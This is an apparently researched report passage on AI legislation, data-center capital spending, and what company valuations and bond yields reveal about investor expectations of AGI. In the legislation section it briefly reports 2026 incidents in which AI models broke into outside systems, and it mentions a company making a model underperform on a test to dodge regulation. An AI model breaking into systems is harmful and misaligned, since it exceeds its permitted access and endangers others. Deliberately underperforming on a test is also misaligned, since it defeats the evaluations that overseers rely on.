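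Defenders of thresholds can answer that compute is only used to determine which developers must look for dangers. Testing every model for biological risk would impose costs on thousands of harmless projects, and a company could make its model do badly on a test to avoid regulation, whereas it can't easily hide a large data center. These are good reasons to use compute as a first filter, though weaker ones for relying on it alone. The EU's system handles exceptions better than the American laws do because officials can add models by name.

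The revenue test in California and New York was meant to spare startups and universities, but it also spares a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, like Anthropic in 2022. In California, such a laboratory would not need a safety framework, though it would still have to report critical incidents if it trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Waiting for evidence

Many opponents of SB 1047 wanted proof of danger before regulation. Rules based on guesses can burden the wrong companies and miss the harms that actually occur, and they are hard to repeal. Newsom's experts took a middle position in their draft report of March 2025. They compared the problem to nuclear weapons, whose destructive power people could predict without seeing one explode. They were unsure whether the most extreme warnings about AI were right, but thought that inaction would be very harmful if they were. They proposed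 making companies disclose more, so that a later legislature would have evidence.

Waiting to legislate is riskier when legislatures act slowly. EU negotiators agreed on their model rules in December 2023, and enforcement began 32 months later. If the yearly chance of AGI were 15 percent, the chance of it arriving within 32 months would be about 35 percent. California's SB 53 took effect faster, three months after Newsom signed it, but Wiener had by then been working on legislation for frontier models for more than a year and a half.

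The incidents of 2026 support both sides of the argument over legislating early. Models broke into outside systems, so it was reasonable for legislators to plan for loss of control in 2023. But the AI Office gained its powers only after the Hugging Face attack, and still had few staff to use them. Early legislation was useful mainly because officials did not have to start drafting that summer.

### Washington and the states

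In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. On December 11, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so New York Governor Kathy Hochul could still sign the RAISE Act eight days later.

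The most ambitious federal attempt came on June 4, 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in the House. The draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and have auditors examine the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For anyone who expects AGI by 2029, three years is a long time to suspend state laws unless the federal audits are a good replacement.

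Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Members of the new Congress have shown interest in stricter regulation, and Amodei has outlined a bill for frontier developers. But Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax", and Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any law would have to survive a presidential veto. Londono still sees room for a light set of federal rules. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) also think a federal standard is possible, but they expect state laws to keep differing.

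## 2024 onward: capital spending on data centers

Companies that build data centers have to plan for AI that does not exist yet. A very large site can take about three years to build, so a company that started one in 2025 had to estimate how much computing power it would want in 2028. Executives who expected AGI by then had a reason to build more than their existing customers needed. They might also have built because customers were already waiting or because a rival was building.

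Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers, chips and power supply. Most of this spending comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers.

### Spending from 2022 to 2026

The finance researchers Wachter and Wachter (2026) compiled figures for five hyperscalers, mostly from company filings, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. The last column adds the companies' guidance from October 2026, which *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) compiles for all of them except Oracle. All figures are in billions of dollars.

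| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in June | 2026, guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – |
| All five | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | – |
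| Without Oracle | 150 | 141 | 219 | 360 | 690 | 720–740 |

Spending did not rise in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. It grew by 51 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025, and the June forecast implied a further 98 percent in 2026. The 2026 figure is somewhat inflated because Microsoft's and Oracle's figures up to 2025 are for fiscal years ending in June and May, respectively, while their 2026 figures are for roughly the calendar year. Their increase for 2026 therefore includes 18 months of growth. The three companies that report by calendar year planned an increase of about 75 percent.

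The four companies in Fitzgerald's count spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their October guidance was about 6 percent above the June forecast for the four. If Oracle's forecast of $65 billion still holds, all five will spend around $795 billion in 2026. Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion in October because other companies were late delivering capacity. Amazon and Google expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach a combined $1 trillion.

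These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. They leave out xAI and several smaller data center companies, which together spent about $40 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter find that the five-company total rose from 0.6 percent of US economic output in 2022 to a forecast 2.4 percent in 2026. Spending in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 percent. The comparison with US output is approximate because the companies also build outside the United States.

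### Stargate

On January 21, 2025, OpenAI and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate, a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centers for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) said the company would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations, and Oracle and the investment firm MGX also invested. The announcement emphasized jobs, economic benefits and national security, and mentioned AGI only near the end, where it called the project a critical step on the path to AGI.

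OpenAI has signed contracts much faster than its partners have built data centers. In July 2025 it agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity with Oracle, in a deal worth more than $300 billion over five years, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025). The five new sites announced that September raised the planned total to nearly 7 gigawatts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reported that by the end of April 2026 OpenAI had contracts for 10 gigawatts, a goal it had set for 2029. By then "Stargate" had become a name for all of OpenAI's data center plans, so the 10 gigawatts doesn't measure the progress of the original venture alone.

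Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that only about 0.6 gigawatts was running that month, at Abilene, Texas. Work had begun at six other sites, and Epoch AI projected that the seven together would exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, comparable to New York City's peak demand for electricity. At least three of them will burn natural gas on site rather than wait for a grid connection, which is probably faster but more expensive. The builders clearly value speed, but a company with customers waiting would also pay for speed, whether or not it expected AGI soon.

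Some of the plans have already changed. OpenAI gave up an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took on the neighboring 900-megawatt site. OpenAI also paused a British project because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Then in August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on an Ohio campus with a planned capacity of 10 gigawatts, as much as its original goal. Nvidia will be the exclusive chip supplier and is backing the financing of the first 5 gigawatts, as Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*.

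### Commitments that run for decades

AI developers mostly rent their computing power and commit to paying for it years before they know what they will earn. OpenAI signed deals worth roughly $1 trillion in 2025. An analyst quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* thought OpenAI was "in no position" to make such commitments, since it might lose about $10 billion that year. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, after earlier publicizing a figure of $1.4 trillion, according to torre.news' *OpenAI resets spending expectations* (2026). The larger figure covered about eight years, so the difference is not simply a cut.

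When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it disclosed that by November 2026 it had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). About half falls before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026).

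Anthropic's customers have committed to much less than Anthropic has. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months, so about $17 billion came in the third quarter. At that rate, it would take in $68 billion in a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months after September. Anthropic therefore needs more growth just to cover these payments, before paying its staff.

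Dario Amodei of Anthropic has some of the shortest public AGI timelines of any chief executive, but he has described buying less computing power than those timelines might suggest. At a conference in December 2025, he said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considers possible. Buying too little would send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave the company unable to pay. In February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a developer who bought enough for the fastest growth could go bankrupt if that growth came a year late.

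The hyperscalers have also made long-term commitments. Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, up from $332 billion six months earlier. It had another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet started.

### How beliefs change the amount worth building

Wachter and Wachter's model makes it possible to calculate how much a belief about future progress should affect investment. In the model, the AI sector's output *Y* depends on its productivity *z* and its capital *K*, meaning data centers and equipment:

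Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

The capital share, α, determines how strongly output responds to extra capital. Wachter and Wachter set it at one-third. Each year there is a probability *p* that productivity will jump, multiplying *z* by e^ξ, so ξ is the logarithm of the jump's size. Companies have to choose next year's capital before they know whether the jump will happen. They keep adding capital until the expected return on the last dollar only just covers depreciation (δ) and the return that investors require (r). The amount of capital they want is then:

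K* = z × [α/(r+δ)]^(1/(1−α)) × [1−p+p·e^((1−α)ξ)]^(1/(1−α))

The three parts multiplied together are the productivity that AI has already reached, the cost of capital, and a belief term. If nobody expects another jump, *p* is zero and the belief term equals 1. Now suppose that a jump would multiply productivity by 2.7 and that its probability rises to 50 percent:

- 2.7^(2/3) is about 1.94, the amount by which a jump would raise the return on a given stock of capital.
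- The average of 1 (no jump) and 1.94 (a jump) is 1.47.
- 1.47^(3/2) is about 1.78.

Companies would want 78 percent more capital, even though AI had not improved. By the same calculation, they would want 22 percent more at a probability of 15 percent, and 6 percent more at a probability of 4 percent.

The effect on a single year's spending is much larger. In Wachter and Wachter's example, the change of belief raises desired capital from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion. Maintaining the old amount takes about $417 billion a year, because a quarter of the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete annually. Reaching the new amount within a year takes $1,715 billion, about four times as much. If the probability then fell to 4 percent and no jump had come, companies would want only $1,763 billion of capital. They would still have about $2,220 billion after a year's depreciation, so they would stop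 buying. Real companies can't adjust this quickly, but their capital spending should still swing more sharply than their beliefs.

In this model, a jump is any advance that multiplies the AI sector's productivity, *z*, by 2.7, which could happen well before AGI. The simple version assumes that companies can change their capital every year, so only the probability of a jump next year matters. Real data centers take longer to build, so forecasts for several years ahead matter more in practice.

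### What the spending implies

Wachter and Wachter use the model to infer from spending what managers must believe. They assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough to replace worn-out equipment, which at 25 percent depreciation implies $620 billion of existing capital. Spending for 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, including their own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. If a single jump in productivity before 2024 justified all of this spending, that jump must have multiplied productivity by about 2.7.

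They assume that in both 2028 and 2029 there is a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size the following year. The table shows the outcomes by the end of the decade, when AI's share of output would be higher than the roughly 3 percent it was before the boom.

| Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output | Addition to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
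| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

Wachter and Wachter assumed that managers were responding to progress that had already happened, so the estimate of 2.7 is not evidence that they were. By setting *p* close to zero until 2028, they attributed all the spending through 2027 to realized productivity. They defend this on the grounds that very few people foresaw AI's potential for growth in 2024. Yet by January 2025 the Metaculus median for general AI was already July 2031.

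They acknowledge that if managers did expect more jumps, the first one could have been smaller. By a rough calculation with their formula, if managers saw a 50 percent yearly chance from 2024 of another jump as large as the first, a first jump of 1.9 times would be enough. The belief term would then be 1.42, and 1.9 × 1.42 is about 2.7. Spending figures reflect only the product of the two, so they can't be used to work out how much came from belief.

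The timing of the spending is a little more informative. In a standard model, companies invest heavily right after a single jump and then slow down, but actual investment accelerated. Wachter and Wachter suggest that long waits for equipment and power may be the reason. A rising probability of further jumps or growing customer demand would also make investment accelerate.

The implied jump also depends on the depreciation rate, and falls to 2.2 times if that rate is 15 percent instead of 25. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent for 2028 and 2029 to represent maximum uncertainty, not to estimate managers' beliefs. They support the choice partly with a Metaculus median of about 2028 that they looked up in March 2026, although the Longterm Wiki's copy of the same question showed September 2032 that month. Most importantly, the method shows only what managers would have to believe for their spending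 to be sensible. Managers could be wrong, or could be spending for other reasons.

### The risk of building too little

Executives have argued since 2024 that building too few data centers is riskier than building too many. In July 2024, two chief executives made arguments for this that don't depend on when AGI arrives. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai told investors that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, and that Google could use any excess equipment for other things. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that many companies might well be overbuilding, but that a company that fell behind would be badly placed for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years.

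In October 2025, Zuckerberg gave investors a reason that did involve timelines. He said that some people expected superintelligence within a few years, and others in five to seven years or longer. He wanted Meta to build capacity early so that it would be ready for the most optimistic case. If superintelligence came later, Meta would use the extra computing power in its existing business, which he said could already profitably use more than it had. At worst, he said, Meta would build more slowly until it needed all the capacity it had built.

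This is a hedge, and whether it makes sense depends on the value of spare capacity as much as on the forecast. If building early costs an extra $200 billion, all of it wasted if superintelligence comes late, and the chance of it coming early is 20 percent, the expected waste is $160 billion. Building early then makes sense only if being unprepared would cost Meta more than $800 billion. If the existing business can use three-quarters of the spare capacity, the amount wasted if superintelligence comes late falls to $50 billion, and the threshold falls to $200 billion. A company with a large advertising business can therefore justify building early with a fairly low probability of early superintelligence, while a startup with no other use for the chips would need a higher probability.

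Other executives explain their spending without mentioning superintelligence. In October 2026 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that spreading the spending over 25 years would be more convenient, but the opportunity was here now. He expected Amazon's cloud business to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald, who tracks how often the companies mention superintelligence when they report results, counted no mentions from Amazon or Google that quarter. Executives choose their words for shareholders, so this is weak evidence of what they privately expect, but it does show that they think they can defend the spending to investors on ordinary commercial grounds.

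### Defense against rivals

*The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, considers what the owner of the world's only AI company would do if certain that AI will be as transformative as the internet. The owner would wait for some revenue, see how new cooling systems perform, and avoid locking in designs that better chips might soon make outdated. Strong belief in AI therefore explains why a company would eventually build a great deal, but not why it would build so fast.

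The essay attributes the speed to competition. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are defending a cloud market worth $250 billion a year, so when one of them builds more, the others have a reason to follow. Land, power and skilled labor are scarce, and a company that waits may lose them to a competitor. A company rich enough to survive large write-offs might even overbuild deliberately, because smaller competitors can't afford to keep up.

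In a simple example, two companies share a market that will bring in $100 billion of profit. A company that builds early wastes $20 billion. If both wait or both build early, they split the market equally, but if only one builds early, it gets 80 percent.

| | Rival waits | Rival builds early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | $50 billion | $20 billion |
| Company builds early | $60 billion | $30 billion |

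Each company does better by building early, whatever its rival does, so both build and each ends up with $30 billion instead of $50 billion. Neither needs to believe that AGI is close, but the result depends on how large they think the market will be. Building early gains a company 30 percent of the market at a cost of $20 billion, so it pays only if the market is worth more than about $67 billion. Rivalry and belief in AGI therefore overlap as explanations for the spending, because expecting AGI can push a company's estimate above that point, and competition then makes both companies spend more than either would alone.

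In discussing their estimate, Wachter and Wachter say that if each company invests as though it will win most of the market, the companies' combined spending will exceed what any one consistent forecast could justify.

### Customers and cash flow

Demand from paying customers is the most straightforward explanation for the spending, and by late 2026 it was strong. In the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, and revenue from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48 percent (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said that demand still exceeded supply. A company with more demand than it can meet would build more data centers even if it thought AGI was decades away.

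Revenue has not kept up with spending. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, meaning the cash left after operating costs and capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026 from $209 billion a year earlier. All but Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta's revenue grew by 26 percent that quarter while its capital spending nearly doubled. Meta expects its Muse AI models to become profitable only after it cuts the cost of running them by more than 90 percent and increases their revenue.

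Wachter and Wachter assume depreciation of 25 percent and a required return of 15 percent, so each dollar invested in data centers has to bring in 40 cents a year after operating costs. Capital in their model grows by about $1,050 billion between 2022 and 2027, so the companies would need roughly $420 billion a year in additional profit before depreciation. The spending through 2027 pays for itself in this model even if no further jump comes and AI reaches only 8 percent of the economy. The model therefore doesn't support the conclusion, which some people draw from sums this large, that the hyperscalers must be counting on AGI.

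Customer demand also partly reflects expectations about the future, because AI developers are among the largest customers. In January 2026 Microsoft said that OpenAI alone accounted for about 45 percent of its backlog of signed contracts. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers and $9.7 billion, about 80 percent of the total, on computing and infrastructure to develop future models. A hyperscaler that builds a data center for Anthropic is responding to a signed contract, but Anthropic signed it partly because of what it expects later models to do.

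## What company valuations and bond yields say about expectations

Investors who buy shares in an AI developer are paying for its future profits. They lose money if they are wrong, so what they pay is better evidence of their beliefs than an opinion survey. But a share price depends on everything that could affect a company's profits, not just AGI. Government bonds offer a separate test, because AGI would change how much it is worth saving, even for people who own no AI shares.

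### Anthropic's price and its revenue

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). OpenAI, which has not listed its shares, was valued at $852 billion in a funding round the same year.

In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value, including employees' stock options and restricted shares, at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and $1.75 trillion at the close. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*,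 gave a closing value of $1.3 trillion, probably because that figure leaves out those options and restricted shares.

Anthropic's value fell by about $250 billion between the opening trade and the close. Probably few people changed their minds about AGI in those hours. A commentator quoted by CBS News attributed the volatility to the company's potential and to very different opinions about how profitable it would be.

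Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. The offer price was expensive, at about 22 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, but the valuation had grown more slowly than sales. Twelvefold annual growth is about 6.5-fold over nine months, while the valuation rose about fourfold in the nine months from February, presumably because investors had already paid for some of the growth. Shorter AGI timelines may have contributed to the rise, but revenue alone could account for it.

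### A high price without AGI

By a rough calculation, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $400 billion in five years, six times the current rate, to justify its offer price. Suppose investors want a return of 15 percent a year. The company must then be worth about $3 trillion in five years, less than Microsoft was worth in November 2026. If a mature technology company is worth 25 times its annual profit, Anthropic would need to earn about $120 billion a year by then, which takes about $400 billion in revenue at a profit margin of 30 percent. Revenue would have to grow by about 43 percent a year, which is very fast for a company of this size but far slower than Anthropic has been growing.

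A company could do this by selling coding tools and other software to businesses, without ever building AGI. An investor who thinks AGI is 30 years away could therefore pay $83 a share.

An investor with a very different view could pay the same price, so we can't tell from the price alone which view a buyer holds. Suppose an investor thinks Anthropic has a 10 percent chance of building AGI and being worth $30 trillion in five years, and a 90 percent chance of being worth nothing. The expected value is again $3 trillion.

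Belief in AGI could also make Anthropic's shares less attractive. If AGI caused a catastrophe, shareholders would get nothing, and governments might tax or take over a company that automated most work. Competition from rivals could eliminate the profits. Anthropic's valuation is good evidence that investors expect AI to be a very large business, but weak evidence about when they expect AGI.

### The interest-rate rule

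In a January 2023 forum post, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) as a test of investors' expectations. They argued that these rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. They developed the argument that November in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

The argument starts with a household that can either spend a dollar now or lend it for a year at a real interest rate *r*. Next year's money is worth less to the household if it is impatient, if it might not be alive to spend the money, or if it expects to be richer by then. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is consumption. If γ is 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar. The household is indifferent between spending and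 lending when:

1 = (1 + r) × β × (1 − x) × E[(C₁/C₀)^(−γ)]

Here β is a number slightly below 1 that represents impatience, *x* is the chance of extinction during the year, and E means the average over possible outcomes. C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next. If the growth rate of consumption follows a bell curve with average *g* and variance V, taking logarithms gives approximately:

r = ρ + x + γg − ½γ²V

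The term ρ is the yearly discount for impatience. The real rate rises with the chance of extinction, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not see. It also rises with expected growth, because people who expect to be rich would rather borrow now than save. Uncertainty lowers the rate, because people save more to protect against bad years, when an extra dollar matters most.

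Chow and colleagues give an example that assumes γ = 1, impatience of 1 percent a year and no uncertainty or extinction risk. Growth of 1 percent a year then produces a real interest rate of 2 percent, close to what rich countries were used to. At 30 percent growth, the threshold above which they call growth transformative, the rate would be 31 percent. Good and bad outcomes from AI would both push the rate up, so the test does not require investors to agree on whether AI will be safe.

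In data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher long-term real interest rates tended to precede faster growth. An analysis using inflation forecasts for 89 countries found a similar relationship. But these data cover only ordinary changes in growth, and nobody has observed how bonds behave before growth of 30 percent.

### How much belief a low rate rules out

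The contrast between 2 and 31 percent exaggerates how sensitive bonds are to AGI, because it assumes that investors are certain. Suppose instead that growth stays at 1 percent for ten years and then has some probability of jumping to 30 percent for the next 20 years. The same formula gives the real yield on a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years.

| Probability of the jump | 30-year real yield |
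|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 21.3% |

A 10 percent chance of the greatest boom in history adds less than half a percentage point to the bond's yield. People in the boom would be so rich that the bond's payment would hardly matter to them, so its price today depends almost entirely on the other 90 percent of outcomes. If the possible event after ten years were extinction instead of a boom, yields would be nearly the same as in the boom case at every probability up to 90 percent.

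When Chow and colleagues wrote their post, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The table suggests that low rates are strong evidence against a widespread, confident belief in near-term transformative AI, but much weaker evidence against a belief that it has a 10 or 20 percent chance. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), recorded in March, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations still weren't showing up in interest rates.

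One possible reason is that people with short timelines have little to gain from betting on them. If AGI makes everyone rich or kills everyone, winning the bet is of no use. The sensible response is to spend more now, but a few people doing that can't move a national interest rate. However, a bet could pay off before AGI arrives. If the yield on a 30-year bond with a single payment rises by one percentage point, its price falls by about a quarter. An investor who had bet against the bond would therefore profit as soon as other investors came to expect AGI sooner.

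Growth might not raise interest rates if people care mainly about how their income compares with their neighbors', because growth that enriches everybody would then give them no reason to save less. The same could be true if new products give rich people worthwhile things to buy. In both cases, interest rates would still rise with the risk of extinction.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish note in an appendix to their post that interest rates affect the price of every asset, because investors use them to discount future income. In a simple model, the value of the whole stock market is next year's payout to shareholders divided by r − g, the interest rate minus the growth rate. Faster growth raises both future payouts and interest rates. If γ is 1 and impatience is 1 percent, these two effects cancel out, and the market is worth 100 times its payout at any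 growth rate. If γ is 2, raising growth from 1 to 30 percent cuts the market's value from 50 times its payout to about 3 times. Expectations of an AI boom could therefore lower share prices overall, even if a few AI companies gained.

### Bond yields around model releases

Interest rates also depend on government debt, demographics and central banks, so their level is a poor guide to what investors think about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked instead at how yields changed around AI model releases. The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

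On average, yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after a new AI model was released. Under the simple rule, yields should rise if new models make investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

Most of the decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outside experts had early access to the models, so information may have leaked, but the early decline could also reflect unrelated news. More than half of the release dates were in 2025, often only weeks apart, so Andrews and Farboodi used a regression that adds up the estimated effects of all the releases near a given day.

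They then divided the releases by how the median forecast moved on the Metaculus question on general AI that Barnett opened in 2020. The forecast moved earlier around the dates of 17 releases, and yields fell clearly around those dates. It moved later around the other 13, where the changes in yields were smaller and could easily have been chance.

With so few releases, one unusual month could distort the results. Andrews and Farboodi used three tests designed for small samples:

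- The permutation test compares the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number in each year the same.
- The time-shift test keeps the pattern of release dates but slides the bond data backward and forward by up to 199 trading days. It has to leave out releases after July 7, 2025.
- The rank test checks whether yields fell most around the releases where the Metaculus date moved earlier by the most.

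The table gives the p-values, corrected for testing many bonds at once. A p-value of 0.04 means a result at least this extreme would occur about 4 percent of the time if releases had no effect and the test's assumptions were correct. The windows are the number of trading days before and after each release.

| Releases and test | 15-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
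| All 30, time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts, permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts, time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later forecasts, permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with later forecasts, time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All 30, rank test | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The results for the 17 releases are fairly strong in the shorter window. Also correcting for the choice between two windows doubles the smaller p-value, to 0.014 for these releases in the permutation test and 0.078 for all 30. A clear result for one group and none for the other does not prove that the groups differ. The rank test addresses that directly, and it supports a link between yields and forecasts over the shorter window but not over the longer one.

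Andrews and Farboodi also looked for other explanations for the fall in yields around the 17 releases. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when bond yields were moving for reasons unrelated to AI. Excluding any single date made little difference. When they excluded two or three, yields still fell around the remaining releases, but for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant. The decline at long maturities remained significant after they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

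They then drew their random dates from days that regularly move bond prices, such as those of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, and Treasury auctions. The fall in long-term yields around the 17 releases was still unusual. Yields also fell around the releases when each year was analyzed separately, though those estimates were less precise. Nvidia's share price and the S&P 500, by contrast, mostly moved no more around the releases than around random dates.

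### Why good news about AI might lower yields

In the simplest model, a lower real rate means investors expect slower growth, a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, or more uncertainty. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that uncertainty had changed. If lower expected growth explains the whole decline, each release reduced expected annual growth by about 0.049 percentage points, assuming γ = 2. Over 30 releases that adds up to 1.47 points, more than the 1 percent growth rate in Chow and colleagues' example. It would also be odd for bond investors to become so pessimistic about growth while technology companies were spending as if they expected a boom.

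The other possibility in this model is that each release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points over 30 releases. "Extreme" covers both extinction and an economy so abundant that money no longer matters, because either would make bonds worthless. Since a probability can't fall below zero, investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 2.93 percent a year, which seems high for 2022.

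Bond prices also provide evidence that a change in the perceived risk of extinction can't be the whole explanation. Extinction would make both ordinary and inflation-protected Treasury bonds worthless, so a change in that risk alone would not affect the ratio of their prices when they mature on the same day. Ordinary bonds instead became more expensive relative to inflation-protected ones at maturities of nine years and longer, although the statistical evidence is modest. Investors may have started to expect lower long-run inflation.

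Andrews and Farboodi regard the assumptions behind these estimates as implausible, and discuss models in which AI makes some people much richer than others. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built one in which the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets. People who hold safe bonds may expect to earn and consume less, so they save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) explains that in Maresca's baseline, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca had found that expecting transformative AI could push rates up well before it arrived. Since reasonable models can produce either result, the direction of interest rates can't establish what investors believe.

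A related explanation is that wealthy households save a larger share of their income. If AI makes them richer, they put some of the extra money into government bonds, which could lower yields even while everyone's consumption is rising. On this account, yields fall because investors expect AI to be profitable, and those profits need not come from AGI.

Government debt may also have become safer. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and help the United States pay its debts, so investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this in the price of insurance against a US default, which mostly did not move around releases. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should also have widened after good news about AI. It did not, though this test is imperfect because the same news could make companies safer too. The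 investment manager PIMCO nevertheless thinks AI could lower interest rates in the medium term by increasing demand for safe assets and improving government finances, even if it raises growth later.

None of these explanations shows why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. One possible reason is that the "bad" news also raised expectations of AI. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases where the date for general AI moved later, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. Nearly all of that difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because after that the probability stayed above 95 percent and had little room to rise.

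Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their results suggest that bond investors treat new AI models as news about the whole economy. But AI that only made some companies and households much richer could have a similar effect, so these results are not yet evidence that investors expect AGI, let alone by a particular date.

### Open models

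Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's original study were closed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) responded to the 2025 version by adding more open models, which anyone can download, including releases from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. Its sample had 24 closed models and 23 open ones.

Yields on 30-year Treasury bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points around the closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around the open ones, measured from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. The difference was statistically strong, but the rise after open releases was less certain, and in some other tests it was indistinguishable from the general trend. For all the releases together, the change was close to zero. If that is right, AI releases as a whole may have had little effect on interest rates, and the large cumulative effects in the simplest model disappear.

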